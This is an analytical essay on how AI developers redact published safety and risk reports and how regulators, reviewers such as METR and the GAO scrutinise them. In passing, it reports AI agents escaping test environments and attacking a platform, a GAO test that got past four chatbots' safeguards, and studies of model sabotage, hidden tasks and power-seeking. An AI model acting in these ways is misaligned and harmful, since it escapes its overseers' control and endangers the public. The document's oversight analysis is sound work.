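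A regulator can miss incidents even when companies report to it. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the incidents in which their models broke out of test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

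### Whether it can order a fuller summary

The AI Office has no clear power to order a fuller safety summary. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that companies take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. The public summary of training data falls under Article 53, so the Commission can require a company to improve it. The wording of this power does not include Article 55, which contains the duties specific to systemic risk.

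The Commission might make two other arguments for a fuller summary. It might call the summary a matter of Article 53 compliance, because Measure 10.2 cites part of that article, as well as Article 55, as its legal basis. However, the cited part concerns technical documentation for the regulator, and a developer could reply that it does not cover publication. The Commission might instead treat publication as a way of reducing risk. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues supports this, because it counts the chapter's documentation and transparency commitments among the "governance mitigations". But the Commission can request mitigation measures only after its own evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, and a vague summary of an otherwise acceptable model would not meet that test.

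An agreement is more likely. In talks with the AI Office, a developer may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. To avoid a formal case, a company could offer a fuller summary as one of these commitments. The AI Office can also tell a signatory that it isn't following Measure 10.2, which would weaken the company's claim that it complies with the Act by following the Code.

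Members of the public can do little to start any of this. The AI Office has a complaints tool, but according to Help Net Security, it doesn't cover complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. A business that builds products on a developer's model can complain about those duties, and an employee or contractor can report the developer anonymously through a separate channel.

### The confidentiality duty

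Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others who apply the law to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests this protects, including trade secrets, confidential business information, public and national security, and the effective enforcement of the Act. Samwald and colleagues confirm that the duty covers everything signatories send under the chapter. An official who finds a serious weakness missing from a summary therefore cannot simply publish it.

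Margoni and King read Article 78's duty of confidentiality as conditional, since EU trade-secrets law permits disclosures that other EU law requires or allows. They also rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a company defeat a person's right of access simply by asserting a trade secret. It required an authority or court to weigh the competing interests in each case. On their reading, the AI Act calls for a similar check, although no court has yet been asked to apply it to a safety report.

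The European Commission already has a procedure for reviewing redactions in cases where it may impose a fine. Under the July 2026 regulation, it can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a clearly redacted copy and describe each redacted passage. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also decide that a passage is not secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. The company then has one week to object. If it objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the passage a week or more after notifying the company.

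This is stricter than anything in Measure 10.2, but it was not designed to inform the public. It applies only after the Commission opens formal proceedings, and only the accused company and its outside advisers may inspect the case file. The public might benefit when the Commission publishes a decision, because the Commission can require the company to identify which parts it considers secret. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, reviews drug companies' redactions as part of its routine publication of trial reports.

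The first chance to see the procedure used may come soon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

### Asking the Commission for a model report

EU citizens and anyone living in the EU can also ask the Commission for its copy under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, and they don't have to give a reason. The law covers documents the Commission holds. If a developer let officials read a report through a secure online channel without handing over a copy, the Commission might reply that it has no document to release.

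If it does have one, it must decide whether an exception applies. The law treats the likely reasons for refusal differently:

- Public security is an absolute exception. If releasing a passage about making a pathogen would harm public security, the Commission must withhold it, however much readers would learn.
- The exceptions for commercial interests and for investigations give way to an overriding public interest in disclosure. An official would have to weigh a training method's commercial value against what it tells readers about risk, which the American redaction rules never require.

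The Commission normally consults the company first but makes the decision itself. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. A successful applicant could therefore receive the original document with visible redactions, which is more than Measure 10.2 provides.

The investigations exception may be the hardest to overcome. For some kinds of case file, EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosure would do harm, without examining each document. The Court of Justice accepted this for state-aid files in 2010, partly because outsiders had no right to inspect them under the state-aid rules. Outsiders have no right to inspect AI Act case files either, so the Commission could make the same argument once it opens proceedings. The argument would be weaker for a model report received routinely.

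The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply to its second answer. The Commission can therefore take 60 working days, or 12 weeks, over the two stages without missing a deadline, but it often takes longer. In 2023 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, told the European Parliament that the delays were systemic.

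If the Commission refuses a second time or misses the deadline to answer, the applicant can complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court within two months. The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding. The court can annul a refusal, but the Commission then makes a new decision.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, went to court over an earlier AI system. In November 2018 he asked an EU research agency for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested automated lie detection on travelers. The agency withheld most of them to protect the commercial interests of the project's partners. In December 2021 the General Court annulled part of the refusal. It held that commercial interests could justify withholding information about the technology itself, but not general material on law and ethics. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023, nearly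 five years after his request. Someone who asked for a model report might likewise get the general material but not the technical passages, which would probably include the evidence needed to judge the risk.

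## How developers choose what to withhold

State and European rules let the developer decide first what to redact, so a company's internal policy largely determines what the public can read. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an explicit rule on redactions in risk reports. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

### Anthropic's written rule

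Anthropic lists four reasons for removing material:

- to comply with legal obligations, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties
- to protect intellectual property, including technical details of its models and training methods, trade secrets and "other confidential business information"
- to protect public safety, by withholding information that someone could exploit to cause harm
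- to protect the privacy of individuals

The list of four grounds is not exhaustive, so Anthropic could withhold a passage for another reason without breaking its policy. It would rarely need to, because two of the listed grounds are broad. "Confidential business information" could describe almost any unpublished fact about the company, including an unflattering one, and is broader than the trade-secret ground in the state laws. The contract ground covers whatever Anthropic has promised a partner to keep confidential. The main restraint is a general aim to minimize redactions.

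Anthropic commits to disclosing every redaction, but it only aims to give a brief justification for each, and it expects many of these to be "very high-level". When it removed an appendix from its February report, it cited "public safety considerations", which would be enough under this rule. The requirement to disclose each redaction is new in version 3.4, though Anthropic says its previous risk report already met it.

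The rule applies only to risk reports. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for improving its safeguards, but the policy doesn't commit the company to marking what was removed.

It is also unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic could enforce its promise to disclose redactions. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond it. If the framework Anthropic publishes to comply with SB 53 doesn't repeat the promise, California's Attorney General might have to argue that an unmarked redaction made the risk report misleading.

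Anthropic's earlier wording gave more weight to what readers lose. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gave two reasons for redactions. Either the text would "directly increase" the risk of misuse, or publishing it would expose business secrets without a "commensurate public benefit". The second reason requires weighing the harm to the business against the benefit to the public, so a training method worth millions to a rival might still have to appear if readers needed it to judge the risk. Anthropic added "proprietary" information to this reason in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In a later report, it dropped "directly" from the first reason, so a passage only remotely connected to misuse could qualify.

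Both later reports kept the comparison with public benefit. The four grounds in the current policy don't include it, though Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether its redactions strike a reasonable balance. Staff may still make the comparison, but the policy doesn't require it.

### Who approves the report and who sees the full text

Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then give final approval. Afterwards they send the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from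 other companies' models.

The policy doesn't specify who decides on individual redactions. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpreting it, so the officer or the chief executive would probably settle a dispute over a passage. Both work for the company that publication would harm.

Employees can provide some check, because many see a fuller version of the report. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular internal clearance. It now promises it to at least 200 employees, without saying how it chooses them, and gives the rest of the regular-clearance staff a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share beyond a smaller group, especially as the company grows. Most employees therefore can't check the redactions that may be the most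 important.

An employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. But because the policy's list of grounds for redaction is open-ended, an employee would struggle to show that any redaction was a breach, though it would be easier to prove that the company had failed to mark a redaction.

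### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

In a 2025 statement quoted by McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each risk category it tracks, its reasoning for releasing the model, and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". The last item resembles a test of materiality but is narrower. If OpenAI decided that other evidence outweighed a worrying result, that result might matter a great deal to an outside reader without having been decisive.

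A developer that promises to publish test results can also choose how much to explain about the test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a version of ProtocolQA, a published biology test, with open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. The company made this change to make the test harder and more realistic. It may well have improved the test, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can follow such changes only if the developer documents them well.

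Google, Meta and xAI must follow the state redaction rules if they qualify as large frontier developers, regardless of their own frameworks. So a company's own grounds for redaction matter most for documents that no law requires, such as risk reports.

### What a reader needs to judge a test

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually report the result as a score, but a score such as 71 correct answers to 100 questions about problems in a biology laboratory means little by itself. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, groups what a reader needs to know about such a test under six headings.

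| What the report should include | Why the score is hard to interpret without it |
|---|---|
| The danger that the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question and response | A score of 71 is alarming if the danger level is 60 and less so if it is 90 |
| The number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers | A lenient grader could have turned a 55 into a 71 |
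| The exact model version, the safeguards in operation, and how testers drew out its abilities | A model that refuses dangerous questions gets a low score even if it knows the answers |
| Average or best results, the number of runs and the uncertainty | The model might do much better or worse on another run |
| How people did on the same test, or another comparison | Specialists might score 40, or 95 |
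| The developer's conclusion, what would disprove it, the expected performance of future models, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements | Readers can't tell how the score affected the decision to release the model |

Readers can easily overlook the uncertainty in a test score. If a model scores 71% on 100 questions drawn at random from the problems that matter, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so its true level could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 80%. If human specialists average 64%, the test does not show whether the model is better than they are. A developer could still report "71%, above expert level" without giving the number of questions, and there would be no redaction for anyone to challenge.

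Most of this information is safe to publish. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many times the developer ran a test or how often two graders agreed. The sample question and response are the clearest exception. For these, the standard recommends the arrangement described earlier, in which an independent third party reads the sensitive details and the developer publishes the third party's statement. McCaslin and colleagues also allow developers to use this arrangement for any other detail they reasonably believe would be against the public interest to reveal.

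If a third party, such as a government institute, confirms that the question in a withheld sample is difficult, that the model's answer is correct and that the grading was sound, readers learn most of what they would have learned from the sample itself. They learn very little if the institute confirms only that it received the sample. In either case, the institute sees only what the developer gives it, and one well-chosen sample may not represent the other 99 questions.

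STREAM covers how developers report a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could report a poor test in full and still meet the standard. The first version applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It includes only preliminary guidance on studies that measure how much a model helps people perform a task.

### A public body makes the same choice

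The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, withheld similar details from its own report. In the spring of 2026, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They used a mass-casualty scenario for two of the products and a scenario about attacking the electrical grid for the other two. According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators got past all four products' safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18.

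The GAO's report leaves out the investigators' prompts, their methods of getting past the safeguards, and the name of the product that gave each set of results. The GAO was concerned that disclosure could help others reproduce the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The report summarizes the exchanges instead of printing them and doesn't name the product, as Kevin Walsh of the GAO explained in an interview described in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

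Withholding the prompts is easy to defend because a working prompt is dangerous in itself. The safety case for withholding the names is weaker, because the GAO had already disclosed that all four products supplied usable information. An attacker could use the names to choose which product to try first, but customers and legislators could also use them to hold each company to account. A better reason to withhold them is that the results don't support a comparison. The investigators ran one test on each product, the tasks varied between products, and the GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

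Readers who have only summaries of the exchanges can't judge at least one dispute about the findings. OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and the GAO's own analysis. If the investigators supplied the difficult parts, the result is much less worrying. The GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. Experts advised the GAO on whether the plans would work, which is a separate question from who contributed what. An independent expert with access to the full exchanges could have addressed OpenAI's objection in a short public statement without revealing any prompts.

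Anthropic asked whether the chatbots gave an attacker any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation. It never ran the comparison, so publishing every prompt would not have answered Anthropic's question. The 61-page report includes the companies' replies, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), so readers can see what the companies dispute.

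### Redacting one paragraph

The following invented paragraph comes from a draft risk report. The square brackets stand for a real laboratory instruction.

> The new model correctly answered 71 of 100 questions about laboratory problems, compared with 58 for our previous model and 64 for human specialists. We used 4.2 times as much computing power to train it as for the previous model. In one answer, the model correctly explained [a step in preparing a dangerous virus]. Larkfield Biosecurity wrote and graded the questions under a contract that forbids us to name it.

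The table applies Anthropic's four grounds to each item.

| Item | Legal obligation | Intellectual property | Public safety | Privacy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | No | Weak: a bad result may hurt sales but reveals no method | Weak: a high score might attract attackers | No | Publish |
| Growth in computing power | Only if a supplier's contract covers it | Yes: rivals could estimate costs and plans | No | No | Doubtful |
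| Laboratory step | Possibly, under export controls | No | Yes | No | Withhold |
| Partner's name | Yes, under the contract | Weak: the business relationship may be confidential | Only if thieves might target the firm for its questions | No: a firm is not an individual | Doubtful |

A company that trusts its safeguards enough to release the model can hardly argue that the model's scores are too dangerous to publish. The company should withhold the laboratory step because it could help someone cause mass harm. It is harder to decide how much the text that replaces it should reveal. Naming the virus, or mentioning that textbooks omit the step, might give an attacker a useful hint, so an outside specialist should check the wording.

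Developers can clearly withhold the growth in computing power on intellectual-property grounds. Anthropic gives a model's architecture, cost and size as examples of details that outside reviewers must keep confidential. But the figure can also matter for judging whether a safety threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and would consider it crossed if progress were twice as fast as before and the increase were plausibly due to automated research rather than something else, such as more computing power.

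In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow 3-fold in a year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Suppose a developer reported an 81-fold gain but redacted the growth in computing power. If computing power had grown 27-fold, methods would have improved only by the usual 3-fold. If it had grown 3-fold, methods would have improved 27-fold, and readers would have good reason to suspect that AI was doing much of the research. A rough range for the growth in computing power would be enough to distinguish these cases, and rivals would learn less from it than from the exact figure.

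A confidentiality agreement is a doubtful reason to withhold a testing firm's name, because the developer chose to sign it. If a contract were always a sufficient reason, a developer could keep almost any fact about its testing secret by promising someone not to reveal it. Readers mainly need to know whether the firm is competent and independent. The developer can describe both without naming the firm, although only someone who knows the name can check the description. The developer should also ask the firm for permission to name it before publishing, and could negotiate future contracts that allow it to name its testers.

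The published paragraph might then read:

> The new model correctly answered 71 of 100 questions about laboratory problems, compared with 58 for our previous model and 64 for human specialists. We trained it with three to five times as much computing power as the previous model. [We removed one sentence here for public safety. It describes a laboratory step that the model explained correctly. A government AI security institute read the answer and agrees that it is correct.] An outside firm [name withheld under contract] wrote and graded the questions. It has tested biological knowledge for several governments and has no financial interest in our company.

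A less careful developer could black out the whole paragraph and cite public safety, even though that reason applies to only one sentence in four. This would go against Anthropic's aim of minimizing redactions, but it would meet the firm requirement to disclose that a redaction exists. Readers wouldn't see the test scores or know that the paragraph contained any.

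## Outside reviewers who read the full text but cannot order publication

A reviewer with the unredacted copy would notice if a developer blacked out a whole paragraph of test scores to hide one dangerous sentence. The reviewer could tell the public, but could not make the developer restore the scores. METR has reviewed three Anthropic documents on these terms since August 2025. Two deal with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third is the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report. METR has also assessed four developers together, under different publication rules.

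### The four questions

Anthropic wants outside reviewers to answer four questions about its redactions, and METR used the same four in both sabotage reviews.

- Scope: what kind of information did the developer remove, and how much?
- Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons the developer gave in public?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
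- Materiality: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The balance question takes account of what readers lose, which the American state laws ignore.

Read literally, the materiality question covers only passages that underlie a disagreement. If a hidden passage convinces the reviewer that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the reviewer has no disagreement to report. The redaction would then not count as material, even though readers of the public version can't see why they should accept the claim. A reviewer can avoid this problem by also reporting the redactions that led it to agree, as METR did in its first review.

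Since a redaction can be material and still be justified, a summary is sometimes the most that a reviewer can reasonably ask for.

### The two redactions that mattered in the pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR had both the redacted and unredacted text and found the redactions relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far Anthropic's internal research had progressed. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal where it occurred, which readers of the public version could not have checked.

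METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and thought that publishing the passages would have had little benefit or done harm. But it identified two redactions as material to its assessment. One hid an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance if its methods had not improved. The estimate helped METR accept that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The other redaction hid details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to judge whether a report mainly about Opus 4 also applied to its successor.

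Anthropic added a summary on METR's advice. The published report mentions that the company gave METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, along with some details about Opus 4.1. Readers therefore know what sort of evidence is missing and who has seen it, but they don't know the estimate and would have learned more from a rough range.

METR could not directly verify the estimate either. Anthropic at first shared a little about its method and later explained more of the calculation. On one of the two most important redacted points, the public had to trust METR's review, which had to rely on Anthropic's figures.

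METR's access seems to have been more useful for asking questions than for judging redactions. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not penalized the model for misaligned thoughts in its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Checking only the redactions would not have revealed this error, because Anthropic did not know about it.

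METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had managed only one interview by the time it finished its review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can also expose mistakes. For example, Anthropic came across the transcripts of its fourth break-in while assembling material for METR.

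### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Four of the footnotes gave intellectual property as the reason. METR thought these labels were appropriate overall, but noted that one of the four passages contains no intellectual property and is only commercially sensitive. Anthropic's current policy counts confidential business information as intellectual property, so a label that follows the policy can still mislead a reader who takes "intellectual property" in its ordinary sense.

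The fifth footnote gave public safety as the reason for the redaction, but METR would have written "public safety and operational security reasons". METR's wording suggests, without revealing any of the redacted text, that the passage is at least partly about how Anthropic protects its own operations. Readers of the February risk report had no such hint about its redacted appendix.

METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside, but did not say which passage. Anthropic had not released that information in its March 3 revision, the version METR reviewed, and had no duty to do so.

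The redactions did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. Anthropic had also privately answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers that the report does not reflect changed METR's judgments.

- METR had rated it a significant problem that the report said too little about whether training rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic sent further results, and METR downgraded the problem to minor. It also learned that an automated scan for such rewards had failed on 4% of the training environments, though a basic human review of those environments reassured it.
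- Anthropic disclosed flaws in its experiments on whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than the company reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.
- Anthropic described how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of Opus 4.5. METR concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for the earlier model's behavior to offer strong assurance about the new one.

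METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included this information in its report. The four questions apply only to text that a developer wrote into a document and then removed. If a developer shares an awkward fact only in correspondence, there is no redaction to assess. The public still learned of all three points because METR published them in its review.

Under its confidentiality agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review and could also veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not use the veto, but METR reworded the point about scale and training to reveal less. METR disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the information it had removed. It wants future agreements to let the company redact information but not veto publication.

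### Evidence left out of the report altogether

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) does not assess any redactions because Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any. The reviewed section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had summarized but not published. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

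METR examined some of that evidence, in particular the survey of 16 employees on which the section mainly relied. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could. Five had first answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify their views. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question.

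Another weakness of the form was that its lowest option was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the odds at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put them at 49%. As described earlier, METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion, which it could not have done just by ruling on redactions.

METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one of the section as it stood and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to start with the first. Neither covers the rest of the February report, which includes the sections on chemical and biological weapons and the fully redacted appendix.

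### How long the reviews took

The publication dates below come from METR's *Featured Research* page, and the starting dates from the reviews.

| Document reviewed | METR's official review began | METR published its review | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 20, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 29 |
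| Automated-research section of the February 2026 risk report | March 6, 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 63 |

Anthropic was still revising the pilot report in late October and shared the last version with METR two days before the date on the review, so readers got the report late, but METR's comments came with it or soon after. Anthropic (2026) published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10, the day before METR's official review began, so readers had the redacted text for 30 days without an outside opinion on it. For the automated-research section, the wait was at least 69 days, counting from the end of February.

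METR took 14 days to send Anthropic a first draft of its Opus 4.6 review and another 7 to update it after the company revised its report. METR published the review 8 days later, after Anthropic had checked it. For the automated-research section, the same stages took 39, 13 and 11 days. Most of the time went on reading, asking questions and rewriting, and some of this work improved Anthropic's document as well as the review. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report led METR to drop two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

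A later review can also draw on more evidence, including experience of public use, which a reviewer that had to finish by release day would not have. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 in March if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By May, it was relying substantially on outside evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on what the company originally presented.

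However, a review can soon be out of date. METR noted that its conclusions about automated research did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. According to Zvi, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as that of several ordinary releases combined. If Anthropic published risk reports every three months, its fastest planned pace, a review released 63 days after one report would appear about four weeks before the next.

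### When Anthropic must seek a review

Under section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic treats outside review of its risk reports as an experiment that it will work toward making routine. Review is required only when a report meets two conditions.

The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that its redactions leave out so much important information that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with it. Any of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The policy notes that the employees who see the full text can raise concerns if they think it is.

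These conditions leave out some cases where readers would most want a second opinion. Anthropic could redact its entire analysis of biological weapons without being required to seek a review if no model in the report had crossed the threshold for automated research. By Anthropic's definition, the public could be unable to assess such a report.

The August 2026 report probably did not trigger the rule, despite the fully redacted incident. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the two ways to cross the threshold.

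Since April 29, 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic must then arrange it. The Next Web and Zvi both reported that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and Zvi thought it should at least request one for the next report. The review may be private, in which case the trustees would learn whether the redactions were justified but the public might not.

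When a full review takes place, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask the reviewer for public comments within 30 days of receipt. Of the three reviews so far, only the Opus 4.6 review was that quick. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay the report until the comments arrive, although the company hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

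The reviewer should see almost all of the text, because Anthropic may withhold passages from it only to comply with the law or preserve its own legal rights, not merely because they are sensitive or might leak. Since July 2026, the policy has explicitly allowed several reviewers to read different sections, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. This lets a biologist review the biology, but a weakness described in the security section could undermine an argument in another section, and there might be no reviewer who sees both.

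Reviewers must not disclose Anthropic's confidential information, including its intellectual property and national security matters. Otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This freedom to publish would be hard to reconcile with a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's two 2026 reviews, or with the right it reserves to approve new evaluators' reports.

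The policy also tries to exclude reviewers with a reason to favor Anthropic. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to Anthropic's staff, in a relationship with them or living with them. A reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Since April, the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

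### Four developers in one public report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR published a single report on all four companies on May 19, 64 days after the end of the period it assessed.

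The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR therefore controlled its conclusions, which it had not done in its 2026 reviews for Anthropic, though the companies still decided which facts it could cite.

The public report opens with what METR calls a redaction summary statement. In it, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company had removed something important, METR would have qualified the statement or noted the removal in the text. Readers can therefore tell whether the public evidence is roughly what METR based its conclusions on.

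METR described several weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could leave the exercise without the public being told, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any of its information. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth developer had joined and then left after reading an unfavorable private report. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, which it called a subjective judgment. It did not note when companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

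METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, but METR acknowledged in the risk report that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

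METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. The weight any redaction statement from it deserves depends on whether companies could still leave silently and how serious a redaction had to be before METR mentioned it.

### What a reader learns from "not material"

The more reliably a reviewer would report material redactions, the more readers can trust that reviewer's statement that there were none.

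Suppose that 20 of every 100 redacted reports hide something material. Without a review, a reader should assume a 20% chance that any one of them does. A candid reviewer who detects and reports 18 of those 20, and never raises a false alarm, would clear the other 82 reports. Two of those 82 hide something, so the chance for a cleared report is about 2%. A reviewer who dislikes confrontation might report only 10 of the 20 and clear 90 reports, 10 of which hide something, so the chance would still be 11%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the meaning of a clearance depends on the reviewer's willingness to report problems.

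A veto mainly affects what readers can conclude when no review appears. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the Opus 4.6 review, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had then blocked the review, METR's announcement would have made the missing review look suspicious. A company that leaves an exercise silently doesn't run this risk. The power to veto a review or leave an exercise could also lead a reviewer to soften its published criticism to avoid losing the whole project.

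METR has used different standards for reporting whether a redaction matters. In 2025, it identified redactions that were material to its assessment. In March 2026, it said that the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions, and in May it asked whether any redacted information was important to its conclusions. A redacted passage might have some influence without having a large one, so the three statements are not equivalent.

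All three also refer to METR's own conclusions. METR was judging whether the risk of catastrophe was very low, and a redaction could leave that judgment unchanged but still matter to a customer deciding whether to trust a model with its data. Reviewers could help by commenting on each redaction separately, stating its subject, a better label if there is one, and which claim in the report the redacted text supports. METR's comments on the five Opus 4.6 redactions came close to this.

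### Dependence on access

METR does not accept payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. A company that METR criticizes has no fee to withhold, but it could withdraw METR's access, and METR can't review unredacted text without the company's cooperation.

METR produced 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports on its website in partnership with the models' developers. The other three, produced without any company's involvement, are all about DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR also lists its August 2026 investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a partnership. Testers can study downloadable models without asking permission, but they need the developer's permission to read the full text of a risk report.

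METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, even though Anthropic could have blocked the review. It also disclosed the veto, the rewording and the compromises it made in the four-company exercise, most of which readers could not have discovered otherwise.

In the two sabotage reviews, METR did not call any redaction unjustified, and its strongest objection was that Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage. Anthropic may have redacted sparingly, but a reviewer reluctant to risk goodwill over small disputes would have written much the same thing. Only someone else with the full text could tell which explanation is right. A second reviewer, chosen by the Trust rather than by Anthropic, could check a sample of the same redactions.

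Because the Illinois law requires audits, its auditors will depend less on a company's willingness to be reviewed. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor the following year.

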